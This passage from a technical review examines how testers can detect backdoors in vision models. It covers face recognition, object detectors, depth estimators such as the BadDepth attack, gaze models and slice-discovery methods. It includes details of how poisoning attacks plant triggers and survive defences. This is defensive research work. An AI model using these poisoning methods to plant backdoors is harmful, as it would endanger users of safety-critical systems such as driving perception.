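Splitting the test images by the second object would show much more. Open Images lists the objects in each picture, so a tester could compare photographs with and without jeans without adding new labels. The reported figures imply an error rate of roughly 68% or more with jeans and 28% without. With just 50 photographs containing jeans, this gap would be about six standard errors, large enough to detect even if the tester had checked several hundred kinds of object.

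The model's labels are even more revealing than its error rate. A clean model may also do worse on cluttered photographs, but its mistakes should be spread over several classes. In these experiments, models without a backdoor put none of the images with the trigger in the attacker's class. A tester should therefore count the errors in a subset and check whether they all have the same wrong label.

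Four established defences did badly against the same backdoors. Neural Cleanse identified the attacker's class in only 16% of the models. Two others found less than 10% of the poisoned data on average. The fourth found 65%, but removing those images and retraining lowered the attack success rate by only 4%.

Wenger and colleagues excluded hands, eyes and people as triggers because these appear in so many photographs that they would set off the backdoor by accident. A real attacker has the same reason to avoid very common objects, since each accidental failure could reveal the backdoor to a tester. But the attack also needs enough photographs of the trigger beside other objects to poison the training data, which in this study meant at least 50 for each class. Test data from a similar source should also contain some such photographs.

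### Guessing the trigger and pasting it in

If the test data contain no examples of an object, a tester can add it to clean images. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025, first presented at a 2021 conference), Raj, Pal and Arora tried this on networks that recognise 1,283 people. They trained 50 backdoored networks, each with a different accessory as its trigger: sunglasses, a hat, a bow tie, a false moustache or a mask, in various colours. Each network would identify anyone wearing its trigger as a person of the attacker's choice.

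The defender has a separate collection of 50 similar accessories, which might include red sunglasses but not the pair the attacker used. The simplest approach, which Raj and colleagues call brute force, is to paste each accessory onto clean photographs at many positions and sizes, then count how often the network's answer changes to the attacker's chosen person. The accessories that cause the most changes are the best guesses for the trigger.

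Their own method narrows the search. It first uses the network's weights to compute a pattern that makes the network more likely to identify faces as the chosen person. This pattern doesn't have to look like a real object. The method then finds the position and size at which each accessory best matches the pattern, and pastes it there.

| Test | Guided search | Brute force |
|---|---|---|
| Right type and colour among the top five guesses | 74% | 56% |
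| The same, with 101 unrelated objects added to the collection | 68% | 38% |
| Found an accessory that worked on over 80% of photographs | 92% | 82% |
| Right pair among the top five, when the trigger was two accessories worn together | 20% | 0% |

Brute force is close to a subset test. The tester makes a subset, such as faces with a red hat, and measures how the model behaves on it. Each edited photograph can be compared with its original, as in the paired tests in the previous section, and the tester needs only the model's outputs. The test doesn't require correct labels, because the tester counts how many answers change to the same person.

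It also has the main weakness of subset tests, since it can only find objects that someone thought to include. An attacker who used an earring as the trigger would probably escape a search through hats and glasses. A pasted hat at the wrong angle or size may also fail to set off a backdoor that a real hat would. Brute force therefore tries many positions, and the number of combinations grows quickly when the trigger is two objects.

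However, the tester doesn't need to guess the trigger exactly. A brute-force search found an accessory that worked on most photographs for 82% of the networks, although the correct type and colour were among its top five guesses for only 56%. Backdoors often respond to objects that resemble the trigger, so even a fairly coarse list of objects can be useful.

Clean networks also respond to some accessories. Raj and colleagues tried their guided search on ten clean and ten backdoored networks, and flagged a network if any accessory made it identify more than 80% of faces as the same person. This caught 94% of the backdoored networks on average, but it also flagged half of the clean ones. They suggest that the flagged clean networks have accidental backdoors, which would be natural Trojans.

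### Accuracy by class

Many developers already report accuracy for each class. This might have been enough to reveal a backdoor in *BadNets*, where accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by twelve points with one of the triggers. The attacker had put mislabelled stop signs in the speed-limit class. An attacker who keeps every label correct can reduce that class's accuracy much less, so per-class accuracy may not reveal the backdoor.

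The clean-label attack in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* is an example. Its main experiments used a more effective trigger than the random noise described earlier. The trigger combines an easily learned pattern in the upper left corner with faint noise computed to mislead a network. The attacker added it to 500 CIFAR-10 training images, 1% of the total, all from one class. The other 4,500 images in that class remained clean.

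| Network | Overall accuracy, clean → poisoned | Accuracy on the attacked class, clean → poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93% → 91% | 94% → 93% | 93% |
| VGG-16 | 92% → 91% | 92% → 91% | 91% |
| WRN-34-10 | 94% → 92% | 95% → 93% | 90% |

The attacked class lost one or two points of accuracy, about the same as the whole test set. The drop in the class is weaker evidence than the overall drop because the test set has only 1,000 images of that class. The standard error is about 0.75 points for the class and 0.25 points for overall accuracy, so a one-point drop in the class could easily be chance.

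A more effective trigger requires fewer altered images than random noise, so it leaves almost all of the class unchanged. The result would be much the same with half as many classes or twice as many test images, because the backdoor activates on images that contain the trigger, whatever their class. Splitting clean images by class does not isolate the images on which the model fails.

### DistScan and the boxes that a detector discards

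Counting how often a model predicts each class can be more useful than measuring its accuracy on each class. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for object detectors with a method called DistScan. A detector first proposes many boxes, often several around the same object, then removes the duplicates in a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS). DistScan runs the detector on clean images and counts the predicted classes before NMS.

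The idea is that a detector picks up the class frequencies of its training data. If 60% of the labelled objects are cars, roughly 60% of its early predictions should be cars. Planting a backdoor seems to disturb these proportions even when no trigger is present. The method has four steps:

1. Collect a small set of clean images. For YOLOv5, which predicts boxes from the whole image at once, these are ordinary photographs. For Faster R-CNN, which classifies one proposed region at a time, they are single objects cut out of photographs, ten for each class.
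2. Run the detector and keep every prediction with a confidence of at least 0.0005, before it removes the duplicates.
3. Count the predictions for each class and divide by the total to get a distribution $B$. Do the same with the labelled objects in the training data to get a distribution $R$.
4. Measure how far apart $B$ and $R$ are, and flag the detector if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their average, $M = (B + R)/2$:

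$$\text{JS}(B, R) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c B_c \ln\frac{B_c}{M_c} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c R_c \ln\frac{R_c}{M_c}$$

The sums run over the classes $c$. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical, and it stays finite even if the detector never predicts one of the classes.

Suppose the training labels are 60% cars, 30% people and 10% signs. A clean detector whose predictions are 58% cars, 31% people and 11% signs has a divergence of about 0.0002. If a backdoor that hides people changed the predictions to 70% cars, 18% people and 12% signs, the divergence would be about 0.010, or 40 times as large.

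Wang and colleagues tested DistScan on 288 object detectors, with 18 models for each combination of detector type (two), dataset (two), and condition (no backdoor or one of three attacks). One attack gave objects the wrong label, and the other two were the versions of *Detector Collapse* that fill an image with false boxes or make the detector miss nearly every object. In each of the 12 comparisons, DistScan had to separate 18 backdoored models from 18 clean ones. Its accuracy averaged 96.99% and was at least 91.67% in every comparison.

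These figures are optimistic because Wang and colleagues chose each threshold to maximize accuracy on the models being tested. A real tester doesn't have a set of models known to be backdoored and would have to set the threshold using clean models alone, an option Wang and colleagues also describe.

A fairer measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. DistScan's AUROC was between 0.91 and 1.00 in the 12 comparisons. Another 360 models covered other types of object detector and attacks that insert, mislabel or hide particular objects. On these, DistScan averaged 0.87, while two earlier methods averaged 0.73 and 0.58.

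The results also depend heavily on the settings. For Faster R-CNN on one dataset, raising the minimum confidence from 0.0005 to 0.001 cut the average accuracy from about 95% to 68%. Using whole photographs instead of cut-out objects had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues compared these settings on the same models that produced their main result, so a tester with a different detector might not know which settings to use.

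The backdoored models were also among the easier ones to detect, because Wang and colleagues kept only those whose mAP fell below 0.05 on triggered images. A backdoor that hides one person in a blue T-shirt changes much less of a detector's behaviour and might shift the class frequencies too little to notice.

DistScan needs the true class frequencies of the training data and access to predictions that many finished products don't expose. A dishonest supplier could report frequencies that match the backdoored model. A tester could instead compare the suspect model's predictions with those of clean reference models, but differences in their training data would cause some of the divergence.

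The direction of the shift may help a tester choose subsets. Attacks that add or mislabel objects made the attacker's class more frequent in the early predictions, and attacks that hide a class made it less frequent. If a suspect detector predicts too few people, the tester can focus on subsets of people split by clothing, distance or lighting.

### BPROM and adapting a classifier to a new task

A backdoor in a classifier can show up in how easily the classifier adapts to another task. *Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases its method, BPROM, on visual prompting, which adapts the input and leaves the trained classifier unchanged. To use a CIFAR-10 classifier on another set of images, for example, the tester shrinks each new image, surrounds it with a border of adjustable pixels, and tunes the border until the classifier gives the right answer for as many of the new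 images as possible.

This should work less well on a backdoored classifier. A trigger must be able to move an image from any class to the attacker's class, so the attacker's class ends up next to all the others in the network's internal representation. Huang and colleagues argue that this distorted arrangement is harder to match to the classes of a clean dataset. In their experiments, backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers reached 33% accuracy on the new task with one target class, 24% with two, and 23% with three.

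Low accuracy could also mean that the classifier is poor, so BPROM learns from examples what to expect. The tester trains about 20 small models, some clean and some with a backdoor, and adapts them all to the new task. A second classifier then learns to distinguish the clean models from the backdoored ones by their confidence scores on a fixed set of images. The tester adapts the suspect model in the same way and passes its scores on those images to the second classifier. The method doesn't require access to the suspect model's weights, but tuning the border without them takes many queries.

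On CIFAR-10, BPROM had an AUROC of 1.0 for both a patch trigger and a faint overlay on the whole image. An older method that also learns from example models needed 256 of them and scored 0.92 and 0.955. The backdoors were strong, with attack success rates of at least 98%.

BPROM and DistScan use clean images, as did the distance measure in the mystery shopping study, so they can warn of an added pattern that no subset contains. Unlike DistScan, BPROM doesn't require the class frequencies of the training data, but the tester needs some clean images from the suspect model's original task to train the example models. The experiments used between 1% and 10% of the test set for this.

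BPROM classifies the model as a whole and doesn't identify which images would fail. It also assumes that the trigger works on every class. A backdoor that only makes the model label green cars as birds doesn't have to bring the bird class close to cats or ships, so BPROM might miss it, while testing six photographs of green cars could be enough to expose it.

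## Error by region and condition in depth estimation

A depth model's score on a test set is an average over both pixels and images. If a backdoor affects only one car in a few of the images, both kinds of averaging dilute its effect on the score.

### Averaging over pixels

Suppose the trigger appears in a share $p$ of the test images, and the backdoor affects a region that holds a share $q$ of the scored pixels in each of those images. If the trigger lowers d1 inside the region by $\Delta$, it lowers d1 over the whole test set by $p\,q\,\Delta$.

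Suppose a car covers 3% of an image's scored pixels, and d1 on those pixels falls from 0.97 to 0.20. The image's d1 drops by 0.03 × 0.77, or 0.023. If one image in 100 is affected, d1 for the test set drops by 0.00023. Papers usually give d1 to three decimal places, so rounding would normally hide the drop.

RMSE responds more strongly. If the model puts the car at 40 m instead of 10 m, as in the earlier four-pixel example, the car adds about 27 m² to the image's mean squared error. For a model with a normal RMSE of 2 m, the image's RMSE rises to about 5.6 m. RMSE over all the pixels in the test set rises from 2 m to 2.07 m, or about 3%. A tester with good reference models might notice this increase but would not know which pixels caused it.

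### How BadDepth erases a car

*BadDepth* (Guo et al., May 2025) appears to be the only published backdoor attack on models that estimate depth from a single image. The attacker releases a poisoned dataset without knowing which model the developer will use.

Guo and colleagues added a car driving ahead to each KITTI image. To poison an image, they put a white patch of 40 by 40 pixels on the car and found the car's outline with a segmentation model, which labels every pixel. They set the depth inside the outline to zero and used another model to fill the gap from the surrounding depths. They also printed and photographed the patch several times so that its colour in the training images would match what a camera records. Finally, they augmented the triggered images by rotating, recolouring, resizing and shifting them and adding simulated fog, frost and snow, so that the trigger would keep working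 when the view or the weather changed.

The paper is inconsistent about the filling step. In one version, background replaces the car, but the formula leaves the car's pixels at zero and fills only the area around them. The first version seems more likely, because depth datasets often use zero for a missing measurement, which training ignores.

The researchers tested four depth models at a 10% poisoning rate. For comparison, they also tested two simpler triggers, one in the style of *BadNets* and one called Blend, with the same altered depth maps but no augmentation. The percentages in the table are increases in RMSE on clean images relative to the clean model.

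| Model | d1 on the car with the patch | d1 on clean images, clean → *BadDepth* | RMSE on clean images, clean → *BadDepth* | RMSE rise, *BadNets* trigger | RMSE rise, Blend trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTS | 0.274 | 0.955 → 0.953 | 2.798 → 3.824 m (37%) | 9% | 28% |
| DCDepth | 0.329 | 0.977 → 0.975 | 2.044 → 2.827 m (38%) | 3% | 27% |
| IEBins | 0.199 | 0.978 → 0.974 | 2.011 → 3.009 m (50%) | 18% | 45% |
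| NeWCRFs | 0.167 | 0.974 → 0.964 | 2.129 → 3.405 m (60%) | 15% | 35% |

The figures for the car come from images without added changes of viewpoint or weather, where the simpler triggers worked almost as well. In simulated snow, however, the *BadNets* trigger mostly failed against BTS, with a d1 of 0.884 on the car, compared with 0.342 for *BadDepth*. Five rounds of further training, removing 10% of the network and compressing the images all failed to stop the attack.

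Guo and colleagues also stuck a printed patch on a real car. They had no true depth for these photographs, so they compared each model's estimates with and without the patch. The estimates differed by 10.2 to 13.9 across the four models in ordinary conditions and by 6.6 to 12.6 in simulated bad weather. They don't give the units. A tester can make the same comparison with any suspected trigger, because adding a patch doesn't change the car's distance.

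The paper gives no regional score for a clean model, or for a backdoored model tested on the same car without the patch. A d1 of 0.167 on a large car directly ahead is very unlikely to be normal, but a tester would most want the missing scores, because they would show whether the backdoor also damages depth estimates on ordinary cars.

### The rise in RMSE on clean images

On clean images, the backdoored models' d1 was 0.002 to 0.010 lower than the clean models', but their RMSE was 37% to 60% higher. Guo and colleagues describe the backdoored models' scores as "very close" to the clean models', which is true of d1 but not of RMSE.

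RMSE can rise this much while d1 stays almost the same because d1 allows large errors at long range. If a wall is 60 m away and the model estimates 72 m, d1 counts the estimate as correct because it is within a factor of 1.25, but the squared error is 144 m². Errors of this size on 5% of the pixels would add 7.2 m² to the mean squared error without changing d1. The mean squared error of NeWCRFs rose by about 7.1 m².

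A more worrying explanation is that the backdoored model sometimes erases cars that have no patch. Errors of 30 m on 0.8% of the pixels would also add about 7 m² to the mean squared error and lower d1 by about 0.008, close to the fall of 0.010 that Guo and colleagues report for NeWCRFs. This explanation fits BTS less well, because its mean squared error rose by 6.8 m² while d1 fell by only 0.002. Scoring cars and distant pixels separately on the clean images would help to show which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't do this.

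RMSE can depend heavily on distant pixels. *Selection, Not Fusion* (2026) tested a model that estimates depth from a camera and radar, and found that pixels more than 50 m away made up 5.1% of the total but contributed 44.9% of the squared error. RMSE and mean absolute error depended on almost entirely different pixels.

Augmentation may explain part of the rise, since without it RMSE rose by only 3% to 18% with the *BadNets* trigger. But RMSE rose by 27% to 45% with Blend, which also had no augmentation. Guo and colleagues tested the attack with parts of the augmentation removed, but reported only d1 on the target car, not RMSE on clean images. One row of those results, labelled BTS, repeats figures that the paper gives elsewhere for IEBins.

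Guo and colleagues report no repeated clean runs or error bars in *BadDepth*, so we can't tell how much RMSE normally varies between their models. In *Selection, Not Fusion*, the standard deviation over three training runs was about 0.5% of RMSE. That was a different model on different data, but if *BadDepth*'s models varied by a similar amount, an increase of 37% would be far larger than normal variation.

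The clean scores may not be a fair baseline. Those for NeWCRFs and IEBins are identical to the scores the models' developers published for the standard KITTI test. If Guo and colleagues copied them, the clean and backdoored models may have had different training schedules and test images. Comparing *BadDepth* against the *BadNets* trigger avoids this problem, because Guo and colleagues trained both versions. RMSE was still 25% to 40% higher with *BadDepth*, so the attack seems to increase error on clean images, although nobody has shown which pixels it affects.

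### Dividing the image into regions

A regional test measures error separately for chosen groups of pixels. *MapAnything* (2025), a study of depth models on city streets, offers a template. It used a segmentation model to sort pixels into ground, buildings and barriers, poles and signs, and vegetation, and split them into four distance bands (under 5 m, 5–10 m, 10–20 m and over 20 m). Absolute error grew with distance, but error as a fraction of distance stayed about the same. The study left out vehicles and people, the most important groups when testing for backdoors.

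| Grouping | How to select the pixels | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Object class | Hand labels or a trusted segmentation model | Pixels on the outline may belong to the background |
| Distance | Bands of true depth | Distant objects have few scored pixels |
| Position in the image | A fixed area, such as the lane ahead | The area contains different objects in each image |
| Weather and light | Labels for the whole recording | True depth is less reliable in rain and fog |

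The distance bands must use true depth. If a backdoor makes the model estimate that a car 10 m away is at 40 m, and the tester groups pixels by the model's estimates, the car's pixels fall outside the nearer band and that band's error looks normal.

Even clean models have difficulty estimating depth at the outline of an object. Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, found that many models blur the edge, giving depths between those of the object and the background. They trimmed one pixel from the edge of each object before scoring it. This removes little of a nearby car's area, but 16% of the area of a distant car that measures 26 by 22 pixels.

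Distant cars also need a separate score. A car at 50 m covers about one twenty-fifth as many pixels as the same car at 10 m, so an average over all vehicle pixels mostly measures nearby cars. *Towards Robust Driving Perception* (2026) treats distant moving vehicles as a separate hard case because they cover so few pixels. Scoring each car before averaging over cars gives them equal weight.

A useful score for one car is the median ratio of estimated to true depth over its pixels. A ratio of 4 means the model places the car at four times its true distance. d1 does not distinguish overestimates from underestimates, but an overestimate is usually more dangerous when the car is directly ahead.

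The tester can then count a car as misplaced if its ratio of predicted to true depth is outside the range 0.8 to 1.25. Each car is now either right or wrong, so the significance tests for classifiers apply. Suppose the suspect model misplaces 10 of 80 cars in rain and 12 of 400 in dry weather, while a reference model misplaces 2 of the same cars in rain and 8 in dry weather. The double difference is (12.5 − 3) − (2.5 − 2) = 9 percentage points. The sample size is the number of cars, not pixels, because errors on neighbouring pixels of one car are closely related. Several frames of the same car aren't independent either.

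Conditions that apply to whole images, such as darkness, need the same care. The nuScenes test data in *Selection, Not Fusion* contained 5,282 daytime frames and only 587 night frames, so the overall score mostly reflected daytime error. RMSE was 3.7 m by day and 5.6 m at night. Two training runs of the same model had mean absolute errors of 2.15 m and 2.25 m at night, a gap of about 5%, although the overall error had a standard deviation of less than 0.1% over three runs. A single reference model would therefore be a poor guide to normal error at night.

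None of these groupings would directly expose *BadDepth* on ordinary recordings, because those recordings don't contain the patch. Testing for it requires pasting patches onto cars and comparing the depth estimates before and after. The pasted patches may not need to match the original exactly, because Guo and colleagues trained the backdoor to tolerate changes in the patch's size, angle and colour. This training might also make the backdoor respond to other pale rectangles, such as stickers or paper notices, but they did not test this.

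### Pixels without a true depth

The gaps in lidar depth described earlier matter more in a regional test, because they can fall mostly on the objects under test. *ROVR-Open-Dataset* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes about 200,000 driving frames from three continents, with depths from a single lidar. The dataset's software discards weak laser returns, points behind reflections on the windscreen and points affected by direct sunlight, and leaves these pixels out of both training and evaluation. This type of lidar also tends to miss surfaces that reflect little light, so a dark car may have far fewer scored pixels than a white one.

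Suppose a backdoor erases black cars in heavy rain. If the lidar has no valid returns from those cars, their pixels do not count towards any score. Even with a correct mask for "vehicles in rain", the score then mostly measures error on lighter cars. The tester should report how many pixels and cars in each group have ground-truth depth. If 90% of the daytime cars have enough points to score but only 30% of those in rain do, a normal score for the cars in rain is little evidence about the other 70%.

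The remaining measurements can also be wrong. *MetricAnything* (2026) notes that lidar can produce false signals in rain and fog. Some datasets combine many laser sweeps to fill gaps, but a moving car is in a different place in each sweep, so it leaves a trail of false depths. *Selection, Not Fusion* trained on depths combined from 160 sweeps. Filtering out the trails, along with a related change to the training loss, lowered RMSE by 7% to 10%. In a test set, such trails would inflate every model's error near moving vehicles, which is another reason to compare the suspect with a reference on the same pixels.

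The ROVR data are still a reasonable starting point for a regional test. The test set has about 10,000 frames, with labels for road type and for normal, night and rainy conditions. ROVR is also harder than KITTI, where the best models already have a d1 above 0.98, so overall scores barely distinguish them.

### Checking depth against stereo and other models

Where lidar data are missing, the tester can compare the suspect model's estimates with depths from another source. A stereo system matches points between images from two cameras a known distance apart and calculates depth from how far each point shifts. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduced a test set with lidar depths beyond 400 m. On this test set, the best stereo models were more accurate than models that use a single image, and their accuracy fell less with distance.

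A stereo network can have its own backdoor, particularly if it was trained on the same data as the suspect model. An older stereo method that matches patches of the two images by fixed rules has no training data to poison. It is less accurate, but it should still clearly show the error when the suspect model puts a car at 40 m instead of 10 m. However, stereo works badly on plain road surfaces, in heavy rain and at night, and lidar or the suspect model may also work badly in these conditions.

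A second single-image model from another supplier is easier to obtain, since it needs no extra camera. If its depth estimates differ from the suspect model's on one car but match on the road around it, someone should inspect that image. Matching estimates are weaker evidence, because both models may have been trained on the same poisoned dataset. The two sets of estimates must also be on the same scale, which often means rescaling one first.

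### How rescaling can spread or hide an error

The alignment described earlier rescales a model's estimates for each image by a number $a$, and often adds a number $b$ as well. For scale alone, the least-squares fit is

$$a = \frac{\sum_i \hat d_i\, d_i}{\sum_i \hat d_i^{\,2}}$$

where $\hat d_i$ is the estimate and $d_i$ the true depth at pixel $i$.

This rescaling can spread a local error over the whole image. Suppose a car 10 m away covers 20% of the scored pixels and everything else is 20 m away. The model puts the car at 40 m and gets everything else right. The best-fitting $a$ is 0.625, so rescaling moves the car to 25 m and the rest of the scene to 12.5 m. All the pixels outside the car are then wrong by a factor of 1.6, and their d1 falls from 1 to 0. The regional test would show a failure everywhere, although only the car was wrong. If the car covers 3% of the pixels instead, $a$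 is about 0.92 and the rest of the scene ends up 8% too near, which hardly matters for d1 but would affect AbsRel.

Rescaling can also hide the error completely. When Nugent and colleagues scored a single object, they fitted the scale and shift using only that object's pixels, which suited their study because it was mainly about whether models get an object's shape right. But for the car in the example, this fit gives $a = 0.25$, which moves the car from 40 m back to exactly 10 m. Adding a shift gives the fit more freedom, and in their study it lowered the average error of five models from 3.3% to 1.6%.

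Some tests do the fitting on disparity, which is proportional to 1/depth. *OpenDepth* (2026) does this on night-time driving images and notes that large differences in distant depth become small differences in disparity. Moving a car from 10 m to 20 m changes 1/depth by 0.05, while moving it from 40 m to 80 m changes it by only 0.0125. A test that also scores errors in disparity would therefore give little weight to an erased car in the distance.

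To avoid both problems, the tester can fit the scale on pixels outside the suspected region, such as the road, and score the region with that scale. In the example, $a$ would be 1 and the car would stay at 40 m. If the tester doesn't know which region to suspect, the median of $d_i/\hat d_i$ over the image is a safer scale than the least-squares fit, because wrong depths on a fifth of the pixels have little effect on the median. The tester needs to use the same scaling method for the suspect and reference models.

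### How uneven clean depth models are

A regional failure is suspicious only if clean models do not fail in the same way, and clean depth models have very different weaknesses. *RoboDepth* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2023) tested 42 models on images with 18 kinds of simulated damage, such as fog, blur and noise. Models with lower error on undamaged images were not reliably more robust, and some were less robust.

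The differences between models also depended on the type of damage. RA-Depth had 11% less error than MonoDepth2, the widely used baseline, in bad weather and poor light, but 37% more with blur and other camera faults. A tester who compared RA-Depth only with MonoDepth2 might suspect that RA-Depth had a backdoor that responds to blur.

Nugent and colleagues changed the scenes themselves, whereas *RoboDepth* changed only the images. Their scenes were computer-generated, so they could alter one thing at a time and know the true depth of every pixel. They tested nine models on 13,693 variations of 38 scenes. Each scene contained a chair, desk, cabinet, fish or cactus, and the changes included new lighting, new materials, a tilted camera and thin bars in front of the object.

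The models were fairly stable when the lighting changed but much less so when the focal length did. On a measure of how much a model's error varied between versions of a scene, the average was 0.18 for lighting and 0.55 for focal length. Camera tilt was also difficult for the models. Depth Pro had the lowest average error of the nine, but its error varied the most when the camera tilted. In one rotated picture, it predicted that the middle of a fish was closest to the camera, although the head was closest.

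A model whose depth estimates for cars change sharply when only the light changes therefore deserves more suspicion than one that struggles when the camera tilts. But the study contained no driving scenes, so a tester would have to measure how much estimates normally change on roads.

Nugent and colleagues also compared each model's estimates before and after changes that did not affect the object's true depth. This comparison needs no lidar and suits tests with pasted patches. They used it only for models with a fixed zero point, because other models' estimates can shift as well as stretch between images.

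### Gaze, 3D scenes and a test that nobody has benchmarked

Researchers have also attacked models that estimate gaze, another continuous output. These models predict the direction a person is looking, and some cars use them to check whether the driver is paying attention. Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *SecureGaze* that backdoored gaze models had about the same average error on clean images as clean models. When a person had a piece of white tape on their face, a backdoored model predicted almost the same direction wherever they looked.

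Du and colleagues' detection method searches for a small change to the image that makes the model produce nearly the same output for every face. It was 92.5% accurate on one dataset and 94.5% on another, and most errors were false alarms on clean models. They also tested it on head pose, but not on depth. It would probably need major changes to detect *BadDepth*, which alters only one car in the depth map. The rest of the map still varies with the scene, so triggered images do not share a single output.

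*GHOSTSPLAT* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) attacks models that build a 3D scene from a few photographs. The trigger is a faint pattern over the input images. In one version, it removes whatever is at a chosen point in the scene, and the median depth there rose to 13 times the original. On images without the trigger, a standard measure of image similarity fell slightly for two of the three types of model, from 0.927 to 0.912 and from 0.912 to 0.911, and further for the third, from 0.940 to 0.897.

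In a separate test, where the attack added an object, the trigger changed the model's internal depth estimates 3.45 times as much around the chosen point as in the background. On a clean model, the same pattern changed them slightly less around that point than elsewhere. This supports comparing regions within an image, at least when the trigger is present. Gao and colleagues also showed that comparing the model's views of a scene does not remove the backdoor, because the false scene looks consistent from every angle. A depth check that relied only on the suspect model's own output would have the same problem, so the comparison needs an independent source, such as lidar or stereo.

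No published benchmark seems to measure how well regional error detects depth backdoors. Guo and colleagues measured d1 on the target car to show that their attack worked, while *RoboDepth* and Nugent and colleagues tested models that nobody had deliberately poisoned. A proper benchmark would require training many clean and backdoored models on comparable data, then reporting how often a regional test caught the backdoored ones and how often it wrongly flagged the clean ones. Until someone does this, the case for regional testing of depth models rests on arithmetic and on results from other tasks.

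The closest precedent comes from finance. In *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression*, Li, Kesidis and colleagues (2021) trained a network to estimate the price of a financial option from five numbers. They used 200,000 correct examples and added 2,000 from one small range of inputs, with prices set 50% too high. The network then overpriced about 97% of new inputs in that range by roughly the intended amount.

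The attack raised mean squared error on clean test data by 30%. When the researchers surrounded the false examples with 8,000 correct ones, the error rose by only 2.6%, and the attack still worked. An attacker might be able to reduce *BadDepth*'s rise in RMSE similarly, for example by adding many correctly labelled cars with other kinds of patch. But adding correct examples didn't always reduce clean error. When the attack used a different range of inputs, clean error fell by 5% without the correct examples and rose by 21% with 8,000 of them.

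Li and colleagues looked for the backdoor by comparing the network with a trusted pricing method and searching for inputs where the error reached a local peak. They found 15,847 peaks, but only six had more than 500 training examples nearby, and all six were in or next to the poisoned range. Scarce training data can explain a large error, so a large error is more suspicious where training data is plentiful. The same reasoning could apply to a depth model that fails on a common type of car at a common distance.

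Searching images would be much harder, because an image has hundreds of thousands of pixel values instead of five inputs. The pricing method can also supply the correct answer for any input, whereas lidar gives true depths only for scenes that someone has recorded. Computer-generated scenes partly solve this second problem, since the software that draws them can also record the distance to every pixel.

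## Searching for the failing subset when the trigger is unknown

The tests so far require the tester to choose a condition to check, such as night, jeans or a patch on a car. A tester who doesn't have one in mind can search the test data automatically for groups of images on which the model does badly. Researchers developed this method, called slice discovery, to find ordinary weaknesses.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, state the problem formally. Given a model $f$ and a set of labelled images, find a group $S$ for which

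$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(x), y) \mid x \in S\right] > \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right] + \epsilon$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on an image, for example 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and $\epsilon$ is a margin the tester sets. The group must also be coherent, meaning its members share something a person could recognise. Without that requirement the problem is trivial, because the group of all misclassified images has an error rate of 100% in any model.

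The search needs images the model did not train on, because models fit their training data almost perfectly, including any wrong labels an attacker added.

### Clustering errors and then describing them

One family of methods groups images that look alike and then works out what they have in common. An influential early example is *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which has three steps:

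1. Convert every image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, using CLIP. CLIP is a model trained on captioned images, and it places an image close to text that describes it.
2. Sort the images into clusters by their embeddings, their correct labels and the suspect model's predictions.
3. Average the embeddings in each cluster, subtract the average for its most common class, and pick the phrase whose embedding best matches what is left.

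The second step chooses the clusters that maximise

$$\sum_{i} \log \sum_{j} P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ its correct label, $\hat y_i$ the prediction and $S_j$ a cluster. A larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to the type of error and less to appearance.

To test the method, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each case had a model known to fail on a group that was rare in the training data, had many wrong labels, or broke a correlation the model had learned. *Domino* found the group in 36% of cases, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. It ranked the group's exact name first in 35% of cases.

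For models trained on photographs, CLIP embeddings worked considerably better than the tested model's own internal features. A tester looking for backdoors has another reason to use a separate embedding, because an attacker who controls training can also influence the model's internal features.

Yu and colleagues' own method, MCSD, links each image to its nearest neighbours in the embedding. It then gives each image a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 to maximise

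$$\sum_i w_i \ell_i + \lambda \sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j q_{ij}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on image $i$ and $q_{ij}$ is 1 if image $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of image $i$. A limit on the total weight fixes the size of the group.

Suppose the group may contain three images, and three night images, all neighbours of each other, have losses of 1, 1 and 0.6. Together they score $2.6 + 6\lambda$, because each of the three pairs counts twice. Replacing the third image with a misclassified image that is unrelated to the other two and has a loss of 1 gives $3 + 2\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above 0.1, MCSD chooses the three night images over the mixed group, although their total loss is lower.

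The next table covers 886 publicly available cases of the same kind, all with photographs. It gives the share of images from the known failing group among the ten images most strongly assigned to a discovered group. Spotlight and PlaneSpot are two other clustering methods.

| Method | Learned correlation | Rare in training | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
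| *Domino* | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

Yu and colleagues also ran MCSD on an object detector and BDD100K driving images. It found one group in which average precision for pedestrians was 53.8, compared with 71.4 overall, and another in which average precision for traffic lights was 57.3, compared with 69.2 overall. The sampled images from both groups were all taken at night. The lower precision is probably an ordinary weakness rather than a backdoor. MCSD needs only a loss for each item, so it could also search the depth errors of individual cars, but Yu and colleagues did not try this.

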